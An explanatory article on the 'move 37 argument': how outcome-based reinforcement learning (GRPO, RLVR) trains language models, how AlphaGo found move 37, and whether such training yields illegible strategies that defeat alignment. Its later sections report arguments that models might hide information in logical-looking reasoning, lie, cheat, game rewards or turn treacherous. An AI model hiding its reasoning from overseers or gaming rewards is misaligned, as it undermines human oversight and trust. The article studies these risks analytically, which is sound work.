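# Whether reinforcement learning on outcomes leads language models to strategies humans cannot read (the move 37 argument)

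## How a pretrained language model is trained on outcomes

Developers now train large language models partly by rewarding them for results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. The move 37 argument is that such training may lead language models to strategies that work but do not break down into concepts people understand. It is named after a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and that human experts would almost never have chosen.

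How plausible the move 37 argument is depends heavily on the details of training, especially what the model can already do when the rewards begin and which of its many small choices a reward reinforces.

### Imitation, then trial and score

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed it an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust its parameters (the network's internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues a text the way similar texts usually continue, which is not always what a user wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the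 example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

A language model generates text by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible move, which here is the choice of the next token. A base model is therefore already a policy, and it imitates people because it was trained to match its probabilities to what human authors wrote.

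In reinforcement learning, the learner has no text to copy. It tries something, gets a score (the reward), and shifts its policy toward whatever scored well. The policy classically starts out random, but Lambert points out that with language models it starts as a pretrained model with many abilities. AlphaGo's network similarly imitated human games before it learned from winning and losing. The reward can only select among attempts the model makes, and at first those are the ones that human text has made probable.

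Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of extending them. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores the model's answers. That reward follows human approval, at least roughly, while an outcome reward depends only on the final result. When a program checks that result, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

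Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, recounts that the method was nearly called reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. That name would have been too narrow because, although a mathematics problem may have a single known answer to compare with, a programming task has many correct solutions, and a checker can accept one that its author never thought of. This matters to the move 37 argument because it means that the people who set the task need not know how to solve it.

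### One training step

One problem in Lambert's book is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model first writes out its reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought, listing the primes and adding them up. It then puts its final answer in a marked box. On hard problems, a reasoning model can write 10,000 tokens, and sometimes more than 100,000.

The model does this several times for the same problem, say 16. Because each token is a random draw, the 16 answers differ. The checker then compares the number in each box with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of the reasoning. For a programming problem, the checker instead runs the model's code on test inputs, and some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

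The next step turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an answer did than the model's usual attempt at that problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the other answers in the group provide the comparison. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

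$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one of the 16 answers is correct. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.87, and each of the 15 wrong ones gets about −0.26. If eight of the 16 were correct, each correct answer would get +1 and each wrong one −1. A correct answer's advantage is therefore nearly four times as large when it is the only correct one as when half the answers are correct.

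Part of that difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when almost all answers get the same reward. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed dropping the division because they consider it a source of bias. The lone success would then get +0.94, about twice the +0.5 in the even case instead of four times as much. Lambert worries that this change gives less weight to problems that only a few samples solve, which may be the ones the model can learn most from.

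If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all 16 are right. In both cases the formula strictly gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result zero.

Finally, the training software changes the parameters slightly, making answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO also clips this update. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the model wrote the batch of answers, that token stops contributing to further change in the same direction. Clipping keeps training stable, but it leaves rare tokens little room to become more probable. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the limit applies,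 while a token at 90% can approach 100% without reaching the limit. Lambert notes that this can keep a model from learning key reasoning steps that it initially considered improbable, so several recent variants of the method loosen the limit on increases.

The cycle then repeats with other problems, and eventually with the same ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples goes through its data once or twice, but according to Lambert, RLVR can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

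### When a group contains a success

Since a group without a single correct answer teaches nothing, it matters how often the model succeeds by luck. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 16 tries on average has a pass@1 of about 6% and a pass@16 of about 64%, so about two in three groups of 16 answers would contain a correct answer to reinforce. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of groups would contain one. If it succeeds once in a million, training would take about 62,500 groups, or a million answers, on average to produce one correct answer.

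Many developers therefore choose their problems by difficulty. They sample the starting model before training and keep the problems that it solves between 20% and 80% of the time, a practice that Lambert documents for several open models. He says RLVR makes robust the behaviors that would work only "sparingly" in the base model. One of the main disputes over the move 37 argument is whether RLVR can also produce behaviors that the base model practically never shows. The answer isn't obvious because, as the arithmetic above shows, training reinforces a very rare success very strongly, but only if the model ever samples one.

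### Credit for every token

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and with an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage. In the example with one success, training pushes up the probability of each token in the correct answer with the weight +3.87. These tokens include the step that solved the problem, but also any abandoned false starts, irrelevant remarks, and pairs of errors that cancelled out.

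Over many samples, this partly corrects itself. A useless phrase appears in wrong answers about as often as in right ones, so the updates that raise and lower its probability tend to cancel. A step that helps appears more often in right answers, so its probability rises. Because these updates depend only on success, a step that helps for reasons nobody could explain gains just as much as one from a textbook. The reward also doesn't favour obscure steps over plain ones. If the most probable successful route is an ordinary human one, training reinforces it.

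In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Nobody wrote these strategies into the reward, and their resemblance to reasoning doesn't establish how the model arrives at its answers.

The main alternative is process supervision, which also scores the steps by which the model reaches a result. In the common form, people or programs label each step of many chains of thought as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a separate network (a process reward model) learns to predict the labels. GRPO can use these scores too. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow, so it can differ between parts of the same answer. Lambert adds that the labels record whether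 a step is correct, and a correct step does not necessarily help the model reach the answer.

When people label the steps, process supervision tends to favour steps that people can follow, because a labeller has little basis for approving a step that makes no sense to them. Developers can also score a step automatically, by having the model finish the problem from that point many times and counting how often it succeeds. Each step still gets its own score, but that score depends on outcomes, not on human judgement.

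In practice, few training runs reward only the outcome. Many developers add small rewards for keeping to a format or staying in one language, partly because of experience with models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and some penalise length. These rewards and penalties affect the form of the reasoning but don't depend on whether it is sound.

### Staying near the starting point

Developers have often added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute the penalty, developers sample answers from the current model, divide the probability the current model gives each answer by the probability the reference model gives it, and average the logarithms of these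 ratios. An answer that the reference model would almost never have written adds a large penalty even if it is correct. A single setting controls how heavily the penalty counts against the reward.

The KL penalty was adopted from reinforcement learning on human feedback, where a model can otherwise drift into odd text that exploits flaws in the learned reward model. A checker of mathematics answers is harder to exploit. As training runs grew longer, many teams dropped the penalty, for example when training the reasoning models Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. Lambert writes that one effect of dropping it is to give models room to explore. Arguments that rely on the penalty to keep a model close to human text therefore don't apply to every current model.

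### How large this stage has become

In 2024, RLVR was a small final step in training. Tülu 3, the open model for which Lambert and colleagues coined the term, used about 10,000 prompts for it. A year later, the developers of the open model Olmo 3.1 Think extended their best reinforcement learning run by three weeks on 224 graphics processors (GPUs). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use, puts reinforcement learning at about 1.4 million GPU hours across one full development pipeline. That is 17% of the pipeline's computing, excluding offline generation of training data, and the share is expected to grow. For the reasoning models in that pipeline, reinforcement learning used more computing than any other stage after pretraining.

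Most of those hours went into having the models write answers, even though generating a token takes less arithmetic than the update. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for generating a token, two more for running it through the reference model, and six for the update. Generation takes longer because a model has to write its tokens one after another, which uses the hardware poorly, whereas the update can process a whole answer at once.

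The leading companies publish less. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain call reinforcement learning environments (collections of tasks with their checkers) central to how these companies train models. They cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year. Anthropic now says it has thousands of environments.

A pass or fail result gives the model at most one bit of information. It gives a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely, and about a third of a bit on average when one attempt in 16 succeeds. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that on tasks that take over a million tokens to attempt, the model receives less than one bit per million tokens written. It estimates that the information gained per unit of computing is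 roughly a millionth of what pretraining yields. This is a reason to doubt that rewards alone could teach a model a great deal from scratch. They could still change what a capable model does, since a few bits may be enough to select one of several ways of working that the model already has.

Comparisons between released models suggest that reinforcement learning can change a model's capabilities a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that the usual measure of pretraining, how well a model predicts text, misses what reinforcement learning adds. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1 predict text almost equally well, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, a later reasoning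 model, but scores 137 to o3's 149. These are not controlled experiments. The reasoning models also write far more before they answer, and OpenAI's own curves for o1, reproduced in Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), show accuracy rising both with more training and with more computation while answering.

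## Move 37 and how AlphaGo found it

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. Google, DeepMind's owner, wrote afterwards that the result had surprised its own people too. Move 37 came in the second game, and AI researchers such as Karpathy now use the phrase for any effective machine solution that people would probably not have tried. The move was less mysterious than this usage suggests, and AlphaGo found it in a way that differs in important respects from how developers train language models.

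### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is easiest to secure near the edge, because the edge serves as part of the boundary. Players describe a stone's position by its line, counted from the nearest edge. Stones on the third line secure territory along the side, while stones further in secure less but have more influence over the centre.

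Lee, playing White, had a single stone on the fourth line on the right-hand side of the board. AlphaGo put a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the other stone down toward the edge, but usually lets the opponent gain territory there. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, recalls that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Players considered a shoulder hit on the fifth line too generous because it lets the opponent take territory along the fourth.

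A human operator placed the stones for AlphaGo, and many players who saw the move on screen thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Lee had gone out to smoke. When he came back, he took nearly fifteen minutes to work out a reply. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, said, "It's not a human move" (Wired, quoted in Snell, 2016, *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*). Marc Lanctot, who helped build the program and was watching in DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that people there spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

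Fan later wrote an explanation, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes at length. The exchange helps White make territory on the right, but White was already so strong there that a black invasion would have achieved little. In return, the new stone works with Black's position on the lower side and "casts an invisible net across the board", giving Black prospects all over the centre. A strong player can follow this explanation because it relies on ordinary Go ideas such as territory, influence and coordination between stones.

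Fan's explanation still came after the fact. When he first saw the move, he noted that it went beyond his understanding, although he could tell it was "going in the right direction". The possible continuations are not especially complicated, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting position will be worth the lost territory fifty or a hundred moves later. Fan's account doesn't give a rule for telling this position from a similar one in which the trade would be bad. Silver says, however, that human players now think the move reasonable and treat it as part of Go knowledge.

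Move 37 may not have been as good as its fame suggests. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But in analysis by KataGo, an open-source program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, Black's chance of winning barely changes with move 37 or the two or three moves after it, Black had other moves about as good, and Lee's reply was sound. These views could both be right, since a stone may prove useful in a game that another move would also have won. Move 37 is better evidence that AlphaGo played outside human practice than that the move improved on it. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee is much stronger evidence that it played better than people.

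### Three networks

DeepMind published AlphaGo's design in *Nature* in January 2016, two months before the match, describing the version that had beaten Fan. AlphaGo's training began with imitation, as a language model's does. DeepMind collected 28.4 million positions from human games on KGS, an online Go server, and trained a 13-layer network to predict the move the human had made. According to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), this network predicted the human move correctly 57.0% of the time. The best earlier result was 44.4%.

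DeepMind then copied the network and trained the copy further by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and its reward depended only on who won. Training made every move in a won game more probable and every move in a lost game less probable, whether or not the move itself was good, just as GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that the resulting policy, choosing moves without search, won 80% of its games against the network that imitated humans.

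The third network, called the value network, evaluates positions instead of proposing moves. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who would win if both sides continued to play like the self-play policy. To train it, DeepMind had the self-play policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, together with the final result. Using all of the roughly 200 positions in each game would have required only 150,000 games, but according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a textbook that covers AlphaGo in detail, the network then tended to memorize whole games instead of learning general patterns.

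During a game, AlphaGo used its value network to apply what it had learned from wins and losses. The network summarized the results of millions of games, so the program could evaluate positions nobody had played before.

### How the search weighs a move

AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates possible continuations one at a time and records them in a branching tree. Each simulation started from the current position and followed moves already in the tree until it reached a new position. AlphaGo then had a much simpler and faster policy play the game to the end from there, and combined the result with the value network's estimate of the new position. It added this combined evaluation to the running average for every move along the path.

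For each move $a$ available in a position, the tree stores three numbers. $N(a)$ counts the simulations that have taken the move, $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation they produced, and $P(a)$ is the prior, the probability that a policy network gave the move before any search. A simulation always follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

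where the sum counts all simulations that have passed through the position and $c$ is a constant that the developers set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same rule for AlphaGo's successor. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has hardly tried. It shrinks each time a simulation takes the move, and it slowly grows while simulations go elsewhere. At first the search therefore mostly follows the prior, and with more simulations it increasingly follows the evaluations. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

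An invented example with only two possible moves shows how the search can come to favor a very improbable move under this rule. The ordinary move has a prior of 0.9999 and leads to an even game, with an average evaluation of 0. The unusual move has a prior of 0.0001 and leads to a slightly better game, with an average of +0.1, which corresponds to winning 55% of the time. The constant $c$ is 1, and untried moves start with an average of 0.

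| Visits to ordinary move | Visits to unusual move | Score of ordinary move | Score of unusual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.100 |

For roughly the first 10,000 simulations, the search tries only the ordinary move. By then the ordinary move's bonus has shrunk to almost nothing, so the unusual move's score is slightly higher and the search tries it for the first time. The evaluation is +0.1. From then on, the unusual move always has the higher score, and after about 10,000 more simulations it has more visits than the ordinary move. AlphaGo would then play it. If the unusual move's prior had been 1 in 100, the search would have first tried it after only about 100 simulations.

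The outcome is sensitive to the first evaluation of the unusual move and to the average value of the ordinary one. If the first evaluation had been −0.1, the search would not have tried the unusual move again until about four million simulations had run. If the ordinary move had averaged +0.1 instead of 0, the search would have taken about a million simulations to try the unusual one even once. A low prior can delay a good move for longer than the program has time to search, so finding the move depends on a very early evaluation that favours it.

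This fits what Fan saw in AlphaGo's records after the match. A few moves earlier, the program had predicted a different continuation and was not evaluating the shoulder hit. It chose the shoulder hit only after Lee played move 36.

### Where the 1 in 10,000 comes from

According to Google's post after the match, move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". AlphaGo itself produced this number, as an exhibition text on Google Arts & Culture also notes. It is an estimate by a network trained to predict human moves, not a frequency counted from human games.

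The estimate describes the amateurs and professionals in the training games, not how often someone of Lee's strength would choose the move after fifteen minutes' thought. A network that predicts the player's move a little over half the time may also be unreliable about events as rare as one in ten thousand, so the figure is best read as "very unlikely". With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, and a player choosing among them at random would have been about thirty times as likely to play move 37 as the estimate implies.

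Most points on a Go board are improbable in this way, usually because a stone there would be pointless. Their small probabilities add up. If 300 points had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a human would play one of them on 3% of turns. Move 37 therefore stood out because AlphaGo could recognize a good move among hundreds of improbable ones, not because the move was improbable.

In the published version of AlphaGo, the self-play policy could not have suggested move 37. The priors in the search came from the network that imitated humans, as both *Neural Networks for Chess* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describe, and DeepMind used the self-play policy only to generate games for the value network. DeepMind had tried guiding the search with the self-play policy and found that AlphaGo played worse, even though that policy was the stronger player on its own. The developers guessed that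 this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Variety helps a search because the search can check the candidates itself.

In that design, candidate moves came from human play, AlphaGo evaluated them using what it had learned from game outcomes, and search allowed it to evaluate even unlikely candidates. Self-play training contributed indirectly, by producing the games from which the value network learned what a winning position looks like.

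The version that played Lee was a later one, however. DeepMind's *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes training data for the policy and value networks generated from fast self-play games, with perhaps a quarter of a second of search per move. It doesn't specify which versions used this data, so the priors in Seoul may have come partly from self-play as well as from human games. DeepMind also adjusted how sharply the network's probabilities favoured its top choices, so the prior the search used for move 37 could have been higher than 1 in 10,000.

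Chen and colleagues also show how much AlphaGo's strength depended on its search. Before the match, without retraining the networks, they automatically tuned settings that govern play, including how AlphaGo divided its time between moves. The tuned version won 66.5% of its games against the untuned one. In another experiment, they let the balance between the value network and the quick games change during a game. The best balance relied more on the value network early on, because it was better at judging the whole board in the opening, which is the kind of judgement move 37 required.

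### Lee's move 78

AlphaGo lost game 4 after Lee, again playing White, found a surprising move at turn 78. Google puts the probability of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. Humans can evidently find and understand moves to which the network that imitates them assigns a low probability.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the loss to AlphaGo's search, which discards continuations that seem irrelevant and missed this one because it was so far from the situations AlphaGo had met before. The search rule makes such a failure likely. When AlphaGo considers its own next move, every simulation starts from the current position, so even a candidate with a tiny prior may eventually be tried. An opponent's reply can be tried only in simulations that have already taken the move it answers, and fewer still reach replies several turns ahead. Under the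 same priors, AlphaGo was therefore more likely to find an improbable move of its own than to foresee one of its opponent's.

The low prior can't be the whole explanation. AlphaGo no longer had to predict Lee's move once he had played it, yet expert players considered its moves from 79 to 87 poor. Its evaluation of the new position must also have been wrong for some time. AlphaGo resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 20%. Outcome training had given the program better judgement than Lee's in most positions they reached, but its judgement could fail badly in a type of position that its games had rarely produced.

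### AlphaGo Zero and learning without human games

In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. Its network started with only the rules of Go and learned only by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The new system used a single network for both priors and values, dropped the quick games, and ran on 4 of Google's specialized processors, compared with 48 for the Lee version.

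AlphaGo Zero was also trained differently. AlphaGo's self-play policy had learned only from the results of games, with every move in a game given the same credit. AlphaGo Zero ran a search before each move of its training games, and its network learned to predict both the winner and the share of visits the search had given each candidate move. The search therefore gave separate feedback on each move. In the toy example, the unusual move ends up with more than half the visits, so the network would learn to raise its probability in that position from 1 in 10,000 to more than one half, and to propose it in similar positions. Over millions of games, the network learns to immediately propose moves that previously only a long search could find.

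Move 37 itself seems to have gone through a change of this kind. A recent KataGo network, which also learned from self-play with search, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search begins, which makes it an obvious candidate. A network that imitated the human players of 2016 gave it a probability near zero.

DeepMind also trained a network with a similar design to AlphaGo Zero's on human games, to compare the two. According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, the imitating network was ahead for about the first 20 hours, then levelled off at an Elo rating of around 3,500, while the self-taught one rose above 4,000. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. The self-taught network also became better at predicting who would win professional games, but at every stage it was worse at predicting which moves the professionals would play. The comparison shows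 that its play was stronger than human play and different from it. The book infers that the network had found patterns "that humans do not understand", which the comparison doesn't establish, because a player can differ from experts while using ideas that they would grasp once they saw them.

Silver told the interviewer that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, and then dropped some of them for its own variations. Professionals now study those variations. AlphaGo Zero was rewarded only for winning and trained without human examples, and it found some ideas that humans already had and some new ones that humans could learn.

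These programs owed their strength to search as well as to the network. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played the move to which its network assigned the highest probability. Go suits search unusually well because a program can simulate any sequence of moves exactly and the rules determine the winner. Hassabis notes that AlphaGo found a new strategy within an existing game, and thinks true invention would require more, such as inventing a game as deep as Go.

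The self-play policy of 2016 is the part of these programs most like a language model trained with RLVR. Both start from human examples and then learn from results alone. DeepMind left that policy out of AlphaGo's search, apparently because it concentrated on too few moves. It is unknown whether the policy would have proposed move 37 by itself. The move came from a search that could return to one unlikely candidate thousands of times within a single turn, guided by a value network that could estimate the outcome long before the game ended. GRPO trains no value network, so a language model trained with it on outcome rewards gets no such estimate for an unfinished solution.

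## The argument and its four premises

AlphaGo was a single program playing a board game, so move 37 alone shows nothing about language models. The move 37 argument gets from the game to AI safety in four premises:

1. Outcome training gave AlphaGo a strategy that imitation would not have given it.
2. Outcome training can take a pretrained language model to strategies that its base model practically never produces.
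3. Some of these strategies are not legible: nobody can describe them in human concepts briefly enough for a skilled person to follow and use the description.
4. Alignment methods that rely on human concepts fail for such strategies.

Alignment methods are ways of making a model pursue what people intend. If all four premises are true, outcome training can produce capable models that these methods don't reliably align.

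Premise 1, the historical premise, is mostly true. A network that only imitated human players would almost never have chosen move 37, and AlphaGo's choice depended on a value network trained on outcomes. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this premise, because it follows from the other three if they are true of language models. AlphaGo only makes premise 2 more plausible, and by less than it first appears, because training a language model with GRPO involves no search comparable to AlphaGo's.

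The words "practically never" in premise 2 are necessary because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. They mean that a strategy is too rare to appear in any number of samples a developer could realistically draw.

### A weak and a strong version

The weak version of the argument is that at least one outcome-trained language model will use an illegible strategy that its base model would practically never have produced, and that alignment methods will fail for it. One clear example would prove this version. The strong version is that once developers put enough computing into outcome training, models will solve most hard problems in ways people can't follow, unless someone takes steps to prevent it.

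The strong version needs evidence about how often each premise holds. Suppose a trained model solves half of its hard tasks with strategies its base model practically never produces, half of those strategies are illegible, and alignment methods fail for half of the illegible ones. Each of the three premises about language models would then hold in half the relevant cases, but the methods would fail on only one hard task in eight. The weak version could still matter a great deal in practice, because a model that handles millions of tasks would use even a rare kind of strategy many times, probably most often on the hardest problems, where human practice helps least.

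### What the proponents claim

In January 2025 Karpathy defined a "move 37" as an action, found by trial and error, that is "new, surprising, and secretly brilliant even to expert humans". "You can't get there by expert imitation," he wrote. In a lecture from early 2025 he suggested that the equivalent for a language model might be analogies that people could not draw, a new way of thinking, or a language better suited to thinking than English. He added that models would need a very large and varied set of practice problems to get there. These remarks amount to premises 1 and 2. He raises premise 3 only as a possibility, and his definition does not fit it well, since experts must understand a move at least partly to see that it is brilliant.

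Karpathy has since become more sceptical of reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he considers its reward functions unreliable, easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving, though he still prefers it to fine-tuning on human answers. In his review of 2025, quoted by Willison, he describes models "going back and forth to figure things out", a strategy familiar to students.

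Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious case for premise 2 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, and they welcome the prospect. Silver led the AlphaGo team, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that when people score an AI system's actions before seeing the results, the system cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Many of the players watching move 37, for example, would have marked it down as a mistake. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or carbon dioxide levels for a system that works on global warming.

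Silver and Sutton extend the point to reasoning. A language model that writes text and reads it back can in principle carry out any computation, using the text as its memory. They think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for this, and expect self-taught systems to find better ones. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. They write that it learned to prove theorems "in a manner quite different to human mathematicians". This is evidence that AlphaProof's methods differ from human ones, but it doesn't show that humans cannot read them.

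Another of their examples counts against premise 3. They write that an AI system trained on human thought a thousand years ago might have explained the physical world in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond each way of thinking by experimenting, and a system that only imitated them would have stayed where it was. But Newtonian mechanics, which lay outside earlier human thought, is now taught in schools, so an idea can be far outside what anybody has written and still be legible once somebody finds it.

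Silver and Sutton concede that people may find AI systems harder to interpret once these rely less on human examples and human ways of reasoning. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes a plan by Silver's new company to scale up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, in the hope of "non-human strategies for reasoning". Such a system would be closer to AlphaGo Zero than to the language models in premise 2.

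People who worry about AI safety draw the opposite lesson from similar premises. *o1 is a bad idea*, a post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski about OpenAI's first reasoning model, argues that when a user asks an ordinary language model to reason step by step, any improvement in its answer comes, at least roughly, from what the written steps mean. Training like o1's instead rewards "any pattern which results in better answers". This may improve the reasoning, but it may also promote subtle ways for the model to prompt itself, up to a new internal language. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, from late 2024, adds that requiring the steps to look logical might not help, because a model could write logical-looking steps that encode other useful information. It also argues that predicting human text puts little pressure on a model to exceed human ability, whereas human ability is not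 a special threshold when a model is trained to solve problems.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, explains in *Foom & Doom 2* why text-trained models seem benign. In pretraining, when the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to write "a" in that context, so it copies the human behavior it observes. In human text, a person who acts kindly is usually not hiding a ruthless plan. Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behavior into three kinds: nice behavior that stays nice, nice behavior that turns hostile when an opportunity arises, and behavior that is incoherent or rude from the start. Training on human approval removes most of the openly bad behavior, but it can't separate lasting niceness from the treacherous kind because they look the same to a rater. RLVR then "selects on competence", and Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share, partly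 because users report that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

This is an argument about a model's aims more than about legibility, since a model could pursue ruthless aims by methods that everybody understands. Byrnes also limits it in a way that bears directly on premise 2. In an example he calls somewhat made up, a model writes a correct solution to a hard proof problem with these probabilities:

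| Stage | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random parameters, before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After RLVR | 30% |

Pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times, and all later training doubles it about 8 times. Roughly 95% of the doublings therefore happen in pretraining, so Byrnes sees later training mainly as favoring some pretrained patterns over others. But the example assumes that the base model already succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If it succeeded once in a billion, outcome training would have to supply about 28 doublings. Premise 2 is about cases like this. Byrnes says his rule of thumb may stop holding if developers scale RLVR up enough, and that people should then worry more.

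Byrnes does hold a strong version, but about future systems. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a later post of his, says that the extra concern is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he expects to be "systematically different from LLMs as we know them today". In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he discusses RLVR in present models as a "thin layer" of consequentialism (choosing actions by their results). *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion, even granting for the sake of argument that a trained model keeps acting as a character it learned from human text. No such text describes a real superintelligence, so a model that became one would have to extrapolate, and according to the post there is no reason to expect it to extrapolate toward what people would want.

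Several people objected to the strong version in the comments on Demski's post. One expected that systems rewarded only at the end of tasks lasting a year or more would need far too much training, so systems with more frequent feedback would outcompete them. Demski replied that the rewards need not be that sparse, and that a reward at the end could work for tasks such as writing complete formal proofs, playing text-based games and predicting what code will output. Another commenter thought that reasoning models rely heavily on pretraining to choose their next step, so pulling a model far from human language would take a lot of data. Such data might exist for mathematical proofs but is scarcer for more ambitious goals. If so, the strong version could be true in mathematics and programming but false elsewhere.

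### New, superhuman and illegible

A strategy is new if people don't already use it, superhuman if it gets better results than the best human practice, and illegible if people can't follow and use a description of it. People often use "move 37" without distinguishing these three properties.

New and superhuman strategies can be easy for humans to understand. The poker program Libratus beat champion players in 2017 partly by making overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Dharna and colleagues note that overbets were not part of top-level play at the time. Any poker player can understand what an overbet is, even if knowing when to make one is hard.

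Illegible text need not reflect a superior strategy. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post about models' written reasoning, quotes a phrase that OpenAI's o3 learned to write, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and doubts that it is more efficient than English, since an efficient language would probably not repeat a word for no reason. The model's writing may instead have drifted because nothing in training discouraged it.

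"New" can also mean either new to people or new to the base model. Outcome training might teach a model to reliably apply a textbook technique to problems where the base model almost never used it. That would confirm premise 2, even though a human expert would find nothing strange in the result. A base model could also combine familiar ideas in a way nobody had written down, and outcome training might only make the combination more common. Evidence that a result surprised people therefore doesn't show that outcome training created the ability behind it.

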